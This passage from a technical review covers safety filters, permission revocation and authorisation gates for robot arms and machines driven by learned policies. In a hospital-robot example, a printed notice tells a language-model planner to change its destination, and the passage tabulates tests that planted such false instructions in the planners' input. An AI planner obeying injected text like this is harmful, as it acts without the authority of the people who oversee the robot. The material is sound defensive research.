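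The filter depends on the policy it restrains, because the VLA's attention determines which object the filter exempts. If the VLA reaches for the wrong object, KNOWS may exempt that object from protection. If the attention is too evenly spread to identify a target, KNOWS treats the whole scene as obstacles, which is safer but can prevent the robot from picking anything up. Park and colleagues also simplified the test for whether two ellipsoids are apart, and describe the result as a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

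KNOWS takes 49.3 ms per period, just inside the 50 ms budget. The VLA needs about another 30 ms per period, averaged over a chunk, so the two have to run in parallel. Park and colleagues used two workstation graphics processors.

The language-conditioned filter learns more of the safety task. Its critic network uses the camera images, the user's sentence and the robot's state to estimate whether an action can still avoid a violation, and its actor network proposes safer actions. Tabbara and colleagues tested both networks in 50 simulated scenes per task. In these tests the filter corrected only scripted controllers, so the results do not show how it would work with a VLA, whose commands are less predictable.

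In pick-and-place, the filter lowered task completion from 100% to 40%. In table wiping, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to about 6%. Even with exact object positions from the simulator instead of camera images, the collision rates in the two tasks were 46% and 48%, so poor perception does not explain all the failures. In a separate pick-and-place test, the robot hit the named object in 26% of runs when the filter had been trained on that object and in 52% when it had not.

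The main version of this filter chooses a correction by sampling many actions and taking the acceptable one closest to the original command. This takes about 220 ms, more than four times the 50 ms budget. The simulator paused during each calculation, but a real arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel 55 mm in that time. The other version executes the actor's output directly, which takes about 43 ms. Its collision rates with camera images were slightly lower, at 44% in pick-and-place and 66% in wiping. Tabbara and colleagues give no guarantee for either version.

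The Simplex trial had a narrower safety task, and its safety layer did not depend on a learned component. Jäger and colleagues ran the robot on an outdoor test track three times, with the monitor predicting 12 control periods (0.6 s) ahead. The largest deviations in the three runs were 0.37, 0.39 and 0.41 m, against a limit of 1 m. Apart from switches at the start and end of the track, the fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 s. There was no comparison run with the neural network alone, so the results do not show whether the robot would have crossed the limit without the monitor. The monitor does not detect obstacles, so it would let the robot hit a pedestrian standing on the planned path.

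### When no correction satisfies the limits

When a bottle stands between the gripper and the forearm, moving the gripper away from the bottle may bring the forearm closer to it. There may then be no command that satisfies every barrier condition, and whether the arm has any protection left depends on how the filter responds.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, faced this problem with a humanoid that a person controls remotely. Their filter keeps the robot's tool 5 cm away from a switch next to the one it has to operate. There is no learned arm policy in this system, but the filter handles a missing solution more cautiously than most of the filters for learned policies:

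| Filter | Response when it finds no acceptable correction |
|---|---|
| Multi-link (Agarwal) | Executes the VLA's original command and logs it |
| OSCBF (Morton and Pavone) | Allows a violation, with a large penalty in the optimisation |
| Language-conditioned (Tabbara and colleagues) | Executes the learned actor's average action |
| KNOWS (Park and colleagues) | Makes an emergency stop |
| Humanoid switching (Liu and colleagues) | Holds the last position command and tries again in the next period |
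| Trajectory shield (Thumm and Althoff) | Executes a stop that it has already verified |

The multi-link filter's response removes the protection when the limits conflict. An emergency stop is better, but it may come too late because the arm keeps moving while it brakes. Liu and colleagues check the arm's next pose before sending a command. If the full movement fails the check, they try a half, a quarter and an eighth of it. The check does not cover a complete braking movement, so the 5 cm margin has to absorb any overshoot.

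If the multi-link filter verified a stop for every command it accepted, as the trajectory shield does, it would still have a checked movement to execute when a calculation had no solution. Verifying stops would require a model of braking, because the filter currently assumes the arm reaches the commanded velocity immediately. The filter would also have to cover the elbow and upper arm.

A verified stop would not correct a misplaced ellipsoid, because the check would use the same wrong estimate. A moving hazard could also hit the stationary arm. Agarwal does not report how many periods had no solution, so it is unclear how many of the remaining collisions a verified stop would prevent.

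### Avoiding the hazard but failing the task

A filter's correction can put the robot in situations that were rare in its policy's training. Hu and colleagues describe arms that rise over an obstacle to an unusual height and then move erratically, without returning to the task. In Agarwal's tests with a stationary hazard, the robot avoided the hazard but failed its task in 1.50% of episodes without a filter and in 21.94% with a filter that used all five ellipsoids.

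One remedy is to brake along the policy's path. According to *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), this keeps the robot in more familiar states but doesn't help when it has to go around an obstacle. The paper instead lets the filter move the robot off the path and trains the policy on demonstrations that complete the same task by different routes.

Another approach applies the constraints while the VLA is generating its actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports that this method avoided collisions in 82.81% of SafeLIBERO episodes and completed the task in 81.62%, both higher rates than a filter that corrects one action at a time achieved. But the safety mechanism becomes part of the action generator, so engineers would have to check it again whenever they replaced the VLA.

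A filter can also block the task by treating the object the robot has to pick up as an obstacle. Liu and colleagues report that *VLPSA* (2026), a full-body filter for a Franka arm, avoids this by removing that object from its map of occupied space.

### Limits that need little perception

These collision rates are weak evidence of how well a controller can hold an arm to 0.25 m/s, because the controller does not have to recognise anything in a camera image to do that. Sensors measure the arm's joint angles and speeds, and the controller uses the arm's known geometry to convert them into the position and speed of the tool.

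Morton and Pavone show how the calculation depends on the kind of limit. If the arm accepts joint-speed commands, a joint-speed limit is a bound on the command. If it accepts torque commands, the speed limit needs a barrier condition, because torque changes speed only over time. With torque commands, a joint-angle limit or a fixed workspace boundary needs a high-order barrier condition. In simulation, OSCBF enforced 168 conditions at once, including joint limits, workspace boundaries and collision avoidance, at more than 1,000 calculations a second. A person steered the simulated arm towards the limits, and it violated none of them.

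OSCBF had the obstacles' true positions in that simulation, but in Agarwal's tests it had to use estimates from camera images, and collisions occurred in almost half the episodes. Its incomplete coverage of the fingertips also contributed, so the two results do not isolate the effect of perception. They do show that a robot can hit something even when its filter satisfies every condition in its model, if the model misplaces an object or leaves out a finger.

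Limits on the robot's own motion can fail too. The motors may not have enough torque to reach the speed a filter commands, and a filter that relaxes conflicting conditions may relax the speed limit along with the others. Morton and Pavone say their relaxed filter enforces safety in most cases but does not guarantee it, and they leave hardware tests to future work.

Some limits need a little perception. Enforcing the 1 m limit in the Simplex trial requires knowing the robot's position relative to its path, but not recognizing objects. Liu and colleagues measure the cabinets and walls once with the humanoid's head camera, then rely on joint sensors. This works as long as the robot's feet and the cabinets stay in place, and any error in the first measurement lasts for the whole job.

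HDP-P's sample credential contains both kinds of limit. A controller can check the 0.25 m/s speed limit from the joint sensors alone. It can also use them to keep the tool out of "zone_personnel_A" if the zone is a fixed region and someone supplies its coordinates. If the zone is meant to follow the person, the controller has to detect that person at every update, and the limit is only as reliable as the detection.

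## How fast does each layer act when permission or conditions change?

A controller can limit an arm to 0.25 m/s using only its joint sensors. But while the arm is moving, someone may step into the cell or a supervisor may withdraw permission for the job. How far the arm then travels depends on how quickly a signal about the change reaches the motors.

### The delay budget

Five delays can matter:

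- checking a credential before a command goes out
- learning that someone has revoked the credential
- sensing a hazard
- computing a response
- physically stopping

The layers' delays don't all add together. A slow credential check delays the start but doesn't increase the stopping distance. Once the arm is moving, the total response time is the time to learn of a revocation or sense a hazard, plus the time to compute a response and stop.

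In the braking inequality, vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d, the reaction time t covers everything that happens before the brakes act. The tool from the earlier examples, 0.1 m from a plane and braking at 5 m/s², can approach at up to about 0.95 m/s if the reaction time is 0.01 s. That limit falls to 0.62 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 s and to 0.10 m/s with 1 s.

The inequality also gives the time available before braking must start at a chosen speed. At 0.25 m/s the tool needs about 6 mm to brake, which leaves 375 ms. At 0.5 m/s the available time falls to 150 ms.

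The route a stop signal takes can use up all the time available to respond. Standard Bots' *Safety*, part of the manual for the Core robot arm, gives worst-case times for several kinds of stop. A wired emergency-stop button takes up to 50 ms to register, and the full response takes up to 600 ms. An emergency stop from a tablet or browser takes up to 1 s to register and 1.6 s for the full response, and these times depend on the network. At Core's default speed limit of 0.75 m/s, the tool could travel 38 mm before the arm registered a stop from the wired button and 750 mm before it registered one from the tablet.

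### Why a fast check can miss a change

A gateway can check a command in a millisecond, but conditions may still change before it releases the command. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes it for AI agents that manage computer infrastructure. A certificate confirms that an action was safe when the software evaluated it, but another process may change the infrastructure before the agent presents the certificate.

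D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) measured the problem for factory equipment in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*. In their example, a language-model planner decides to restart a conveyor, but an operator pauses the line to clear a jam before the command arrives. The command is still correctly written, but the line is no longer running.

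An emulated controller executed its program every 10 ms and held the true state of the line. The checking software used a slightly delayed copy of that state. In 1,100 trials, the line was paused shortly after a command was submitted, and 567 of the commands took effect on the paused line. The check missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 ms after submission. Over a local Wi-Fi network, the vulnerable period was 20 to 40 ms after submission, and over a long-distance link it began at 160 ms.

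Checking the copy faster would shorten this period but not eliminate it. When the controller itself checked the line's state in the same 10 ms cycle that executed the command, none of the 1,100 commands took effect on a paused line. The trials used software controllers with no conveyor attached, so they tested the order of events and not the machinery.

The controller's check also has a gap. If the operator pauses the line and resumes it before a command arrives, the controller finds the line running and accepts the command, even though someone decided on it before the pause. This happened in 285 of 1,000 trials. In a robot cell, a person might have entered and moved a part in the meantime. D'Agati and colleagues closed the gap by giving the line's state a version number that rises with every change. Each command includes the version number recorded when it was checked, and the controller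 refuses the command if the number has risen since. With this change, the controller refused the command in all 1,000 trials.

The version number must change only when something the command depends on changes. When it also increased with every change to three unrelated variables, each changing 100 times a second, no valid commands ran. When it tracked only the line's state, the controller refused none of the 800 valid commands.

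*NavGPT-3* (2026), a navigation system for robots, raises a permission version number each time permission is revoked, so waypoints that the planner queued before a pause can't set the robot moving again afterwards.

### A permission tied to one motion

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a gate that checks a robot's signed mission before every action. The gate verifies the signature and expiry date, looks up the mission in a revocation registry, and then checks the robot's identity and whether the mission permits the action. A revocation therefore takes effect at the next action, so a robot in the middle of a ten-second action may continue for up to ten seconds after the revocation.

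Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, address this with a simulated 30-tonne excavator. An operator approves a mission contract, which lists the permitted dumping sites, skills and numerical limits. A language model proposes an action, and trusted software converts it into an exact trajectory and checks that the machine can follow it. The gateway then issues a lease, a record that an authentication code protects and that is good for one use. The lease binds together:

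- the proposed action
- the exact trajectory
- the current mission contract
- the machine's measured position, with a tolerance for drift
- the times of issue and expiry

The tolerance is necessary because the machine drifts while it waits with a full bucket. In the loaded tests, all 52 delayed dispatches had drifted by some amount, up to 0.0033 radians (0.2°). A gate that required an identical position would have refused every one. The tolerance ρ comes from

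ρ = m − v̄Δτ/2,

where m is the smallest margin to any joint or cylinder limit along the trajectory, expressed as a joint angle, v̄ is the fastest joint speed, and Δτ is the longest time between the points at which the software samples the trajectory. It came to between 0.096 and 0.115 radians, or about 6°.

The gateway rechecks everything in the lease when it dispatches the trajectory to the machine. It locks the list of revocations during this check, so a revocation either takes effect before the check and makes it fail, or takes effect after dispatch. After dispatch, a monitor checks every 10 ms that the permission is still valid, the contract is unchanged and the joints are within the trajectory's tolerance.

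Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested 14 gateway designs on 672 commands, 552 of them attacks and 120 legitimate. The tests recorded only whether the gateway released each command.

| Gateway | Unauthorised commands released |
|---|---|
| No checks | 504 |
| Physical feasibility only | 504 |
| Mission limits, with or without physical feasibility | 240 |
| Full check at approval, then only authenticity, expiry and single use at dispatch | 120 |
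| Full recheck at dispatch, identical position required | 0 |
| Full recheck at dispatch, with the tolerance | 0 |

The gateway with the tolerance also released all 120 legitimate commands, while the one that required an identical position refused 24 of them. The gateway that did its full check only at approval failed when someone revoked the permission, swapped the contract or target, or changed the machine's state before dispatch.

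The complete gateway took 0.50 ms per case at the median and 2.58 ms at the 95th percentile. It uses authentication codes, so a gateway that verifies digital signatures would need its own measurement. Calculating the tolerance took a median of 0.7 s per skill.

The next tests simulated digging. When the operator closed the dumping site about half a second before dispatch, the gateway that relied on its earlier approval let the machine dump the full load there. A gateway that repeated its mission and feasibility checks at dispatch also allowed the dump, because neither check covered a withdrawn permission. The complete gateway blocked the dump, and the machine held its load until the site reopened.

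A recheck at dispatch can't detect a site closure that happens later. Heydari Shahna and colleagues closed the site at ten different moments between 0.8 and 17.3 s after dispatch, in each of four digging cases. Without a monitor, the machine put up to 1.23 m³ of soil in the closed site. With the monitor and a planned stop, the maximum was 0.33 m³, including soil that was already falling, and no soil landed there if the site closed before dumping began, 11.3 s after dispatch.

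### Freezing the machine or planning a stop

The simplest response to a revocation is to set the target position to wherever the machine is at that moment. A loaded excavator in mid-swing has too much momentum to stop there, so it overshoots and the controller swings it back.

The planned stop instead slows each joint along a fifth-degree polynomial. The polynomial has six coefficients, enough to match the joint's position, speed and acceleration at the start and to fix all three at the end, where speed and acceleration are zero. For a joint at position u with speed v and acceleration a, a stop lasting T seconds ends at

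u + Tv/2 + T²a/12.

The software tries durations from 0.5 to 8 s in steps of 0.05 s and uses the first that passes its checks. It also curls the bucket back if the endpoint would leave it tipped too far to hold its load.

| Response to the revocation | Most soil in the closed site | Time to settle | Peak swing torque, share of nominal limit | Swing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the motion | 1.23 m³ | – | – | – |
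| Freeze the target position | 0.24 m³ | 6.3 s | 102% | 24.9° |
| Planned stop without curling | 0.51 m³ | – | – | – |
| Planned stop with curling | 0.33 m³ | 2.1 s | 74% | 0.05° |

The soil figures are maxima over all the closures tested, and the other columns come from closures while the loaded machine was swinging. Freezing spilled less soil, probably because the bucket stopped tipping sooner. But it held the swing motor at its limit for up to 3.2 s, and the machine took three times as long to settle. The better response can therefore depend on whether the bucket is tipping or the boom is swinging.

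The machine sweeps a large area in both responses. At a point 8 m from the swing axis, a swing back of 24.9° covers about 3.5 m. With the planned stop, the machine barely swings back, but it continues forwards by up to 33°, or about 4.6 m at that point. The planned stop checks joint angles, cylinder positions, oil flow, swing speed and acceleration, but not whether someone is standing in the way.

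### The computing time

Heydari Shahna and colleagues paused the simulated machine while the software calculated each stop, so the spillage and settling figures assume that the calculation takes no time. It took a median of 142 ms, while checking the permission took 0.115 ms. Their proof guarantees that a stop begins within 10 ms plus the calculation time after the system records the revocation, as long as the search finds an acceptable stop. The proof sets no limit on the calculation time.

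A real machine would keep moving during those 142 ms. Its position and speed would no longer match those the software used to calculate the stop, so the software would have to predict where the stop would begin. Thumm and Althoff's trajectory shield avoids the wait because it always has a verified stop ready.

The effect on a robot arm is easy to estimate. The next table takes the tool 100 mm from the plane, with the same 5 m/s² brakes, and combines times from the excavator, the Core arm and a credential with a five-minute life:

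| What happens before braking | Reaction time | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor notices the revocation | 10 ms | 0.95 m/s |
| The monitor notices it, then software computes a stop | 152 ms | 0.50 m/s |
| The signal takes 1 s over a network, then both of these | 1.15 s | 0.09 m/s |
| Nothing happens until the credential expires | 5 minutes | 0.0003 m/s |

A third of a millimetre per second is too slow for any useful arm, so an expiry date can end a job but can't be relied on to keep a tool out of a zone.

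### How the robot learns of a revocation

The monitor's 10 ms begin when the revocation reaches the record it reads, so they don't include the time the operator's decision takes to get there, perhaps from another building. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that a signature and an expiry date show that a credential is unaltered and within its period of validity, but not whether its issuer has since revoked it. To check for revocation, the gateway needs a live answer or a recently signed status record.

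Several methods limit how long a revoked credential stays usable:

| Method | How long a revoked credential can remain usable | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Until it expires | It expires on schedule, perhaps in mid-motion |
| Polling | Until the next status check, plus the reply time | The gateway gets no answer and needs a rule for that case |
| Pushed signal | Until the signal arrives | The signal may not arrive |
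| Limited number of uses | Until the uses run out | The count still applies |
| Condition-bounded key | Until the next use of the key, if a local condition has failed | Local conditions still apply |

Subramanian and Sengupta suggest tokens that last about five minutes and that agents must keep renewing. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s could travel 75 m in that time. Shortening the token's life to 100 ms would require ten renewals a second, each subject to network delays. The alternative is to check the token's status over the network at each use, which Subramanian and Sengupta consider worth the extra delay in most cases. An extra second hardly matters in their holiday-booking example. A robot gateway could accept the same delay before a motion starts, but not in every control cycle.

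Short validity periods also require accurate clocks. D'Agati and colleagues show that if two machines' clocks can differ by up to ε, the checker has to subtract ε from the maximum permitted age. If the clocks can differ by up to 50 ms, a command valid for 100 ms is safe to accept for only 50 ms.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation largely unsolved for tokens that agents pass on without contacting the issuer. It recommends pushing revocations to every service in near real time, and limiting how often an agent may use a token in case a revocation arrives late. The excavator's lease sets the strictest such limit, a single use. But this limit doesn't cut short a use that has begun, and one use can put 1.23 m³ of soil in the wrong place.

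*Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026) proposes a credential that stops working without anyone having to send a message. Its private key never leaves a hardware boundary, such as a security chip, and works only while certain conditions hold. One condition could be that the robot is running the approved software. If someone changed the software, the chip would no longer sign, even if the robot were offline.

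The failed condition takes effect only when the robot next has to use the key. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues say it doesn't close connections that are already open, so a robot could keep receiving commands through them. They suggest limiting how long connections last or closing them with an outside signal. For a VLA, the gateway could require a fresh signature on every chunk of actions. With OpenVLA-OFT's chunks, a failed condition would then end the motion within about 400 ms. A supervisor's decision to withdraw permission still has to reach the robot as a message, because it is not a local condition.

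A system can combine these methods. A pushed signal handles the ordinary case, a short expiry limits the damage if the signal is lost, and a local monitor applies the result every 10 ms.

It also helps to avoid starting a motion that would outlast its permission. In *DynaHarness* (2026), a control system built around an unmodified VLA, each command has a lease and a budget of control steps. A skill doesn't start if it would need more steps than its budget allows. A gateway could likewise refuse a four-second movement if the credential expires in two seconds.

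### What the robot should do when permission ends

*How Industrial Robots Should Respond When Authorization Is Withdrawn* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in the trade magazine *Automation World*, argues that engineers should approve an exit for each action in advance, because stopping halfway through a physical action can create its own risks. Withdrawn permission also differs from a fault or a hazard, because a safe action can still be unauthorised.

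*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) gives the example of a robot that loses its authorisation while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Stopping mid-transfer could cause the harm that the rules exist to prevent. In Eide and Holt's procedure, the robot switches to a restricted mode, slows down, and continues only as far as a safe intermediate state, such as returning the patient to a supported position. It then asks a qualified person to take over and makes a controlled stop if nobody does so in time. An immediate power cut remains available for events such as a collision or a breach of a force limit. Eide and Holt don't set times for these steps and have not tested them.

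For the assembly cell, a reasonable set of exits might be:

| When permission ends | Exit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper is empty and the arm is crossing open space | Stop | Nothing depends on the rest of the movement |
| The arm is carrying a heavy part | Hold it with the power on, then set it down when someone approves | The gripper might drop the part if it lost power |
| The arm has half inserted a part | Finish the insertion | A half-inserted part could fall or jam |
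| The tool is pressing on someone's hand | Retreat | Locked brakes would keep the hand clamped |

Even during these exits, the controller must still slow or stop the arm if there is a hazard, such as someone reaching into its path while it finishes an insertion. The speed limit must also remain in force after the credential expires. If the controller took its 0.25 m/s limit from the credential and dropped it at expiry, the arm might move faster during its exit than it was allowed to while working.

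When the network fails, the right response depends on what the robot has lost. If it can no longer reach the issuer but its controller and sensors still work, its motion is no more dangerous than before, so the arm could finish its current movement and refuse to start another. If it has lost the sensor that locates people, it should stop at once. In *NavGPT-3*, a timeout in the control loop can stop the robot and revoke its permission without waiting for the planner.

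A stop command must not depend on a valid credential, because a gateway that rejected every command it couldn't verify would also block stop commands during a network failure. D'Agati and colleagues therefore let stop commands through even when stored data is out of date or unavailable, and leave emergency stops to a separate safety system. A stop also cancels earlier commands to the same equipment. This rule cut the number of restart commands that went out despite an earlier stop from 238 of 330 to zero.

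Some machines already have suitable exits. Gill-Lakhowal points to PackML, a standard set of states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, but advises engineers to check which actions they cover. The OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* describes a state called Suspended, in which a machine waits for outside conditions to return to normal and then typically resumes without an operator. Automatic resumption suits a machine waiting for parts, but after a revocation it could restart work that nobody has approved again, so the excavator needs a new lease before it moves.

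Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the machine's behavior with the approved plan. In the assembly cell, an integrator could revoke the credential at random moments during a few hundred pick-and-place cycles and record when the arm first slows down. That would measure the whole delay, including the network and computing time that the excavator simulation left out.

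## Which failures does each layer miss?

Each layer can respond only to the faults it checks for. A safety controller lets a robot carry out the wrong task if the robot stays within its physical limits. A gateway passes a dangerous command if the signed credential permits it, and some faults get past both layers.

### Safe actions that nobody authorised

Chepuri and Srivastava, whose AuthGuard-R gate checks a robot's signed mission before every action, describe a hospital robot taking medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that the station has closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The language model treats the notice as an instruction and plans a route there. The new route is as safe as the old one, but nobody with the authority to change the destination has done so.

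In AuthGuard-R, the operator signs a mission token, a credential that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits, conditions on the robot's state, and an expiry time. The language model can propose actions but can't edit the token. Trusted software labels each value in a proposed action with its source, and only an operator or supervisor can set a field such as the destination. Text from a camera may therefore change the model's proposals, but the gate still accepts only what it would have accepted before. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new mission token.

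The credential's limits can also be tighter than the controller's. Suppose the credential for the assembly cell allows 0.25 m/s, the UR10e controller's tool speed limit is 0.5 m/s, and the planner proposes a move at 0.4 m/s. The controller would allow the move, but the authorisation gate would reject it.

A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot executes action a in state s at time t only if both gates accept:

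execute(s, a, t) = authorised(s, a, t) AND safe(s, a).

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker's chance of getting an unauthorised action past the authorisation gate is at most

(chance of forging a signature) + (chance of finding two missions with the same hash).

Both terms are negligible if the cryptography is sound. Other theorems cover replaying a used token and presenting one robot's token to another robot. Induction over the actions also shows that if each gate judges every individual action correctly, every sequence the robot executes is authorised and safe.

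Besides secure cryptography, these proofs require trusted software to translate the operator's request and the model's output faithfully, the gate to apply the signed policy correctly, and the clock and state estimate to be right. The registry of used and revoked missions must also never revert to an older copy, and commands must reach the controller only through the gates.

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorised actions that were physically safe. The safety gate alone accepted all 11, as intended. The two gates together rejected all 11 and still accepted seven legitimate actions. The researchers then planted false instructions among the observations given to two language models acting as planners. The instructions came either from fixed templates or from a second model that rewrote them using the planner's response.

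| Planner | False instructions | Trials with an unauthorised action | Rejected by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 |

The planners proposed an unauthorised action in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109. In 23 of these cases, the attack had targeted a parameter such as speed, force or duration.

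The gate applies fixed rules, so the same mismatch always produces the same result. The 109 actions came from only five categories of attack, so the test was narrower than it may appear from the count. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary. The gate checked symbolic descriptions of actions without a robot, simulator or ROS 2 loop, so the trials couldn't show whether a description matched a real movement.

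The gate wrongly accepted one early action, a return to base when the robot's battery was not low, because the mission allowed the return without requiring a low battery. After Chepuri and Srivastava added that condition, the gate rejected the same action.

### Valid credentials for dangerous motions

An issuer can also sign a limit that is too high, and users often have a reason to loosen limits. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, surveyed robot users and researchers and received 20 replies. About 30% found the default safety measures too limiting for some uses, and 60% had needed to customise them.

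If the issuer signs 2.5 m/s instead of 0.25 m/s, the UR10e's controller still enforces the tool speed limit that the integrator entered separately. But if software copies the signed number into the controller, both layers will enforce 2.5 m/s. Copying prevents the two records from disagreeing, but it also removes the chance of using one to catch an error in the other.

The issuer and the gateway can also use different units. If the issuer means 250 millimetres per second and the gateway reads 250 metres per second, the gateway will accept any speed the arm can reach. The opposite mistake, reading 0.25 metres per second as 0.25 millimetres per second, would make the gateway refuse almost every movement, so someone would soon notice.

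A mistake in the coordinate frame is harder to notice because the controller still stops the arm accurately, but at the wrong plane. Suppose a person's zone begins 0.9 m from the back edge of the table, and the UR10e's base stands 0.3 m in front of that edge. If the controller measures the 0.9 m from the base, it will let the tool reach 0.3 m into the zone. Universal Robots' *UR10e* gives the arm's reach as 1300 mm, so a frame rotated by just 5° misplaces a point at full reach by 113 mm.

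A map that was correct when the issuer signed it can cause the same error later. If workers move the person's bench 100 mm towards the arm, neither the signature nor the safety planes will change.

A planner can also understate the speed. A gateway such as Helixar's checks only declared values, so it will pass the command. AuthGuard-R has the same weakness, because its proofs assume that the translated action describes the physical effect correctly. The arm's controller can catch this error if its own limit is below the real speed.

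*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared checks before and during execution on a simulated UR5e arm with a mobile base. Checks before execution intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions but none of the violations that began during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming close. A monitor running during execution detected 61.3% of those violations. That figure mostly reflects the sensitivity Qin and colleagues chose for each environment, so it is a poor estimate of how a real monitor would perform.

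The monitor detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came close, because it looked for people only under the shared-workspace settings. An operator who chose the empty-cell settings would therefore turn off that protection without any component failing.

A speed limit that is safe for an unloaded arm can be unsafe when the arm carries a load. By the two-mass formula, a UR10e moving at 0.25 m/s hits a clamped hand with about 226 N when unloaded and about 331 N when carrying its maximum load of 12.5 kg. The ISO/TS 15066 limit for brief contact with a hand is 280 N. If the credential's speed limit was calculated for the unloaded arm, the credential would still verify and the controller would still measure 0.25 m/s, so neither check would detect the problem.

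The controller can also misjudge contact force if its payload setting is out of date. An arm that estimates contact force from motor effort has to subtract the weight of its load, so a 2 kg error in the setting can hide about 20 N of real force or add about 20 N that isn't there. Quarta and colleagues say that unexpected changes to the load data can push the applied force past safety limits.

Finally, permitted actions can be dangerous in combination. Helixar Labs' sample credential permits picking, placing, and opening and closing the gripper. Suppose the UR10e lifts a 5 kg part at 0.2 m/s to 1 m above someone's foot and then opens its gripper. The part hits the foot at 4.4 m/s with 49 J of energy, although the arm never exceeded its speed or force limit.

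Chepuri and Srivastava's theorem about sequences doesn't rule out dropping a part, because it defines a sequence as safe when each action is safe in the state where it happens. The safety gate still has to detect that opening the gripper is dangerous while it holds a part in the air. An issuer could add a condition to the mission token that the gripper may open only when the part is resting on a surface, but somebody has to think of that condition first, as with the robot's battery.

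### Faults that defeat both layers

The gateway can check only the commands that reach it. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software on many of the company's arms. If a particular network service was switched on, an attacker who could reach it over the network could run commands on the arm's operating system without logging in, and so compromise the controller. A gateway between the planner and the arm would never receive those commands. Universal Robots fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1 and knew of no public exploitation when it issued the advisory. The advisory does not cover whether the arm's safety-rated functions would have kept working during such an attack.

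A command can also change after it passes the safety check. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019), a survey, describes attacks that exploit the gap between the check and the command's execution. *From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey, notes that attackers may inject messages that have the right format and data types but violate limits on state, timing or motion. Neither attack changes the credential, so its signature stays valid.

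If an attacker can change the safety settings, the controller may no longer enforce the limit. Quarta and colleagues examined an ABB IRB 140, an industrial arm that works inside a cage, and found flaws that let an attacker take complete remote control of the computers that run it. They explain that such controllers read many values from files or set them at runtime, including speed limits, brake characteristics and motor tuning. Changing these values can make a joint overshoot its target or bypass a safety boundary. ABB has fixed most of the flaws. The arm's safety board consists mostly of relays and fixed circuits that users can't reprogram, so an attacker can change less of it than if its safety functions were written in software.

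*Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes a demonstration on an industrial transport robot whose laser scanners and safety controller were meant to cut power to the motors when an object came too close. After researchers altered the safety controller's program, the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. An attacker with the same access could also disable the emergency stop. The manufacturer has since fixed the problem. A credential would have remained valid during the attack because none of its fields had changed.

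The UR10e's checksum reveals an edit to the safety settings only if someone compares it with the recorded value and the screen displays it correctly. Quarta and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters the operator's display can hide the robot's true state, for example by showing manual mode when the arm is in automatic mode.

*From bits to atoms* lists parameter drift, mechanical wear and missed control deadlines as accidental causes of the same kinds of faulty motion that an attacker could produce. Signed firmware protects against tampering but not against a worn brake, so the survey's other suggestions, such as hardware interlocks, also matter.

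A false state estimate can cause errors in both of AuthGuard-R's gates, because both take the state s as an input. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a robot that is in Room 103 while its localisation software reports Room 101. The authorisation gate may then approve an action in the wrong place, and a safety gate that uses the same position will look up the wrong obstacles. At full reach, a 2° calibration error at the UR10e's shoulder would put the tool about 45 mm from its reported position.

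Hobbs and colleagues describe how the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system handles failures in the equipment it depends on. With a failed navigation unit, the automatic recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors this equipment and doesn't start a recovery if it has failed. This prevents a harmful recovery, but the pilot loses the protection until the fault clears.

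Two checks may also share a clock. If the clock runs 20% fast, the credential expires early, which is safer, but a monitor that divides distance by elapsed time reads 0.25 m/s when the tool is moving at 0.30 m/s. If the clock runs slow, the monitor overestimates the speed and the credential stays valid past its expiry time. If the clock stops, both layers can fail because the credential never expires and a check scheduled by that clock never runs. A watchdog timer with its own oscillator would catch a stopped clock.

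A shared processor creates a similar dependency. *CyFence* (2025) considers an attacker who changes a controller's code, target values or tuning, and puts the security check in a trusted execution environment, an area of the same processor that is protected from the attacker. This keeps the check intact when the controller's software is compromised. But the check stops if the processor loses power or locks up, so a relay that cuts the motor power by default is still useful.

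### Needless refusals and harmful stops

When two gates must both accept a command, a mistaken refusal by either one blocks a valid command. If each wrongly blocks one command in a thousand, and the mistakes are independent, a job of 500 commands has a 37% chance of finishing uninterrupted.

AuthGuard-R rejects ordinary actions when a field is missing, the state data is stale or the registry fails. To keep these rejections from trapping the robot, Chepuri and Srivastava propose a small set of separately permitted emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or returning to a marked safe position. They also warn against letting the controller execute the language model's raw output when the gate crashes, because a crash would then let actions bypass the checks.

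There is little evidence about how often such gates refuse legitimate work. Chepuri and Srivastava tested only seven legitimate actions. Qin and colleagues had no false refusals in 1,000 simulated trials, but expect some in real use. They attribute their result to the clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation.

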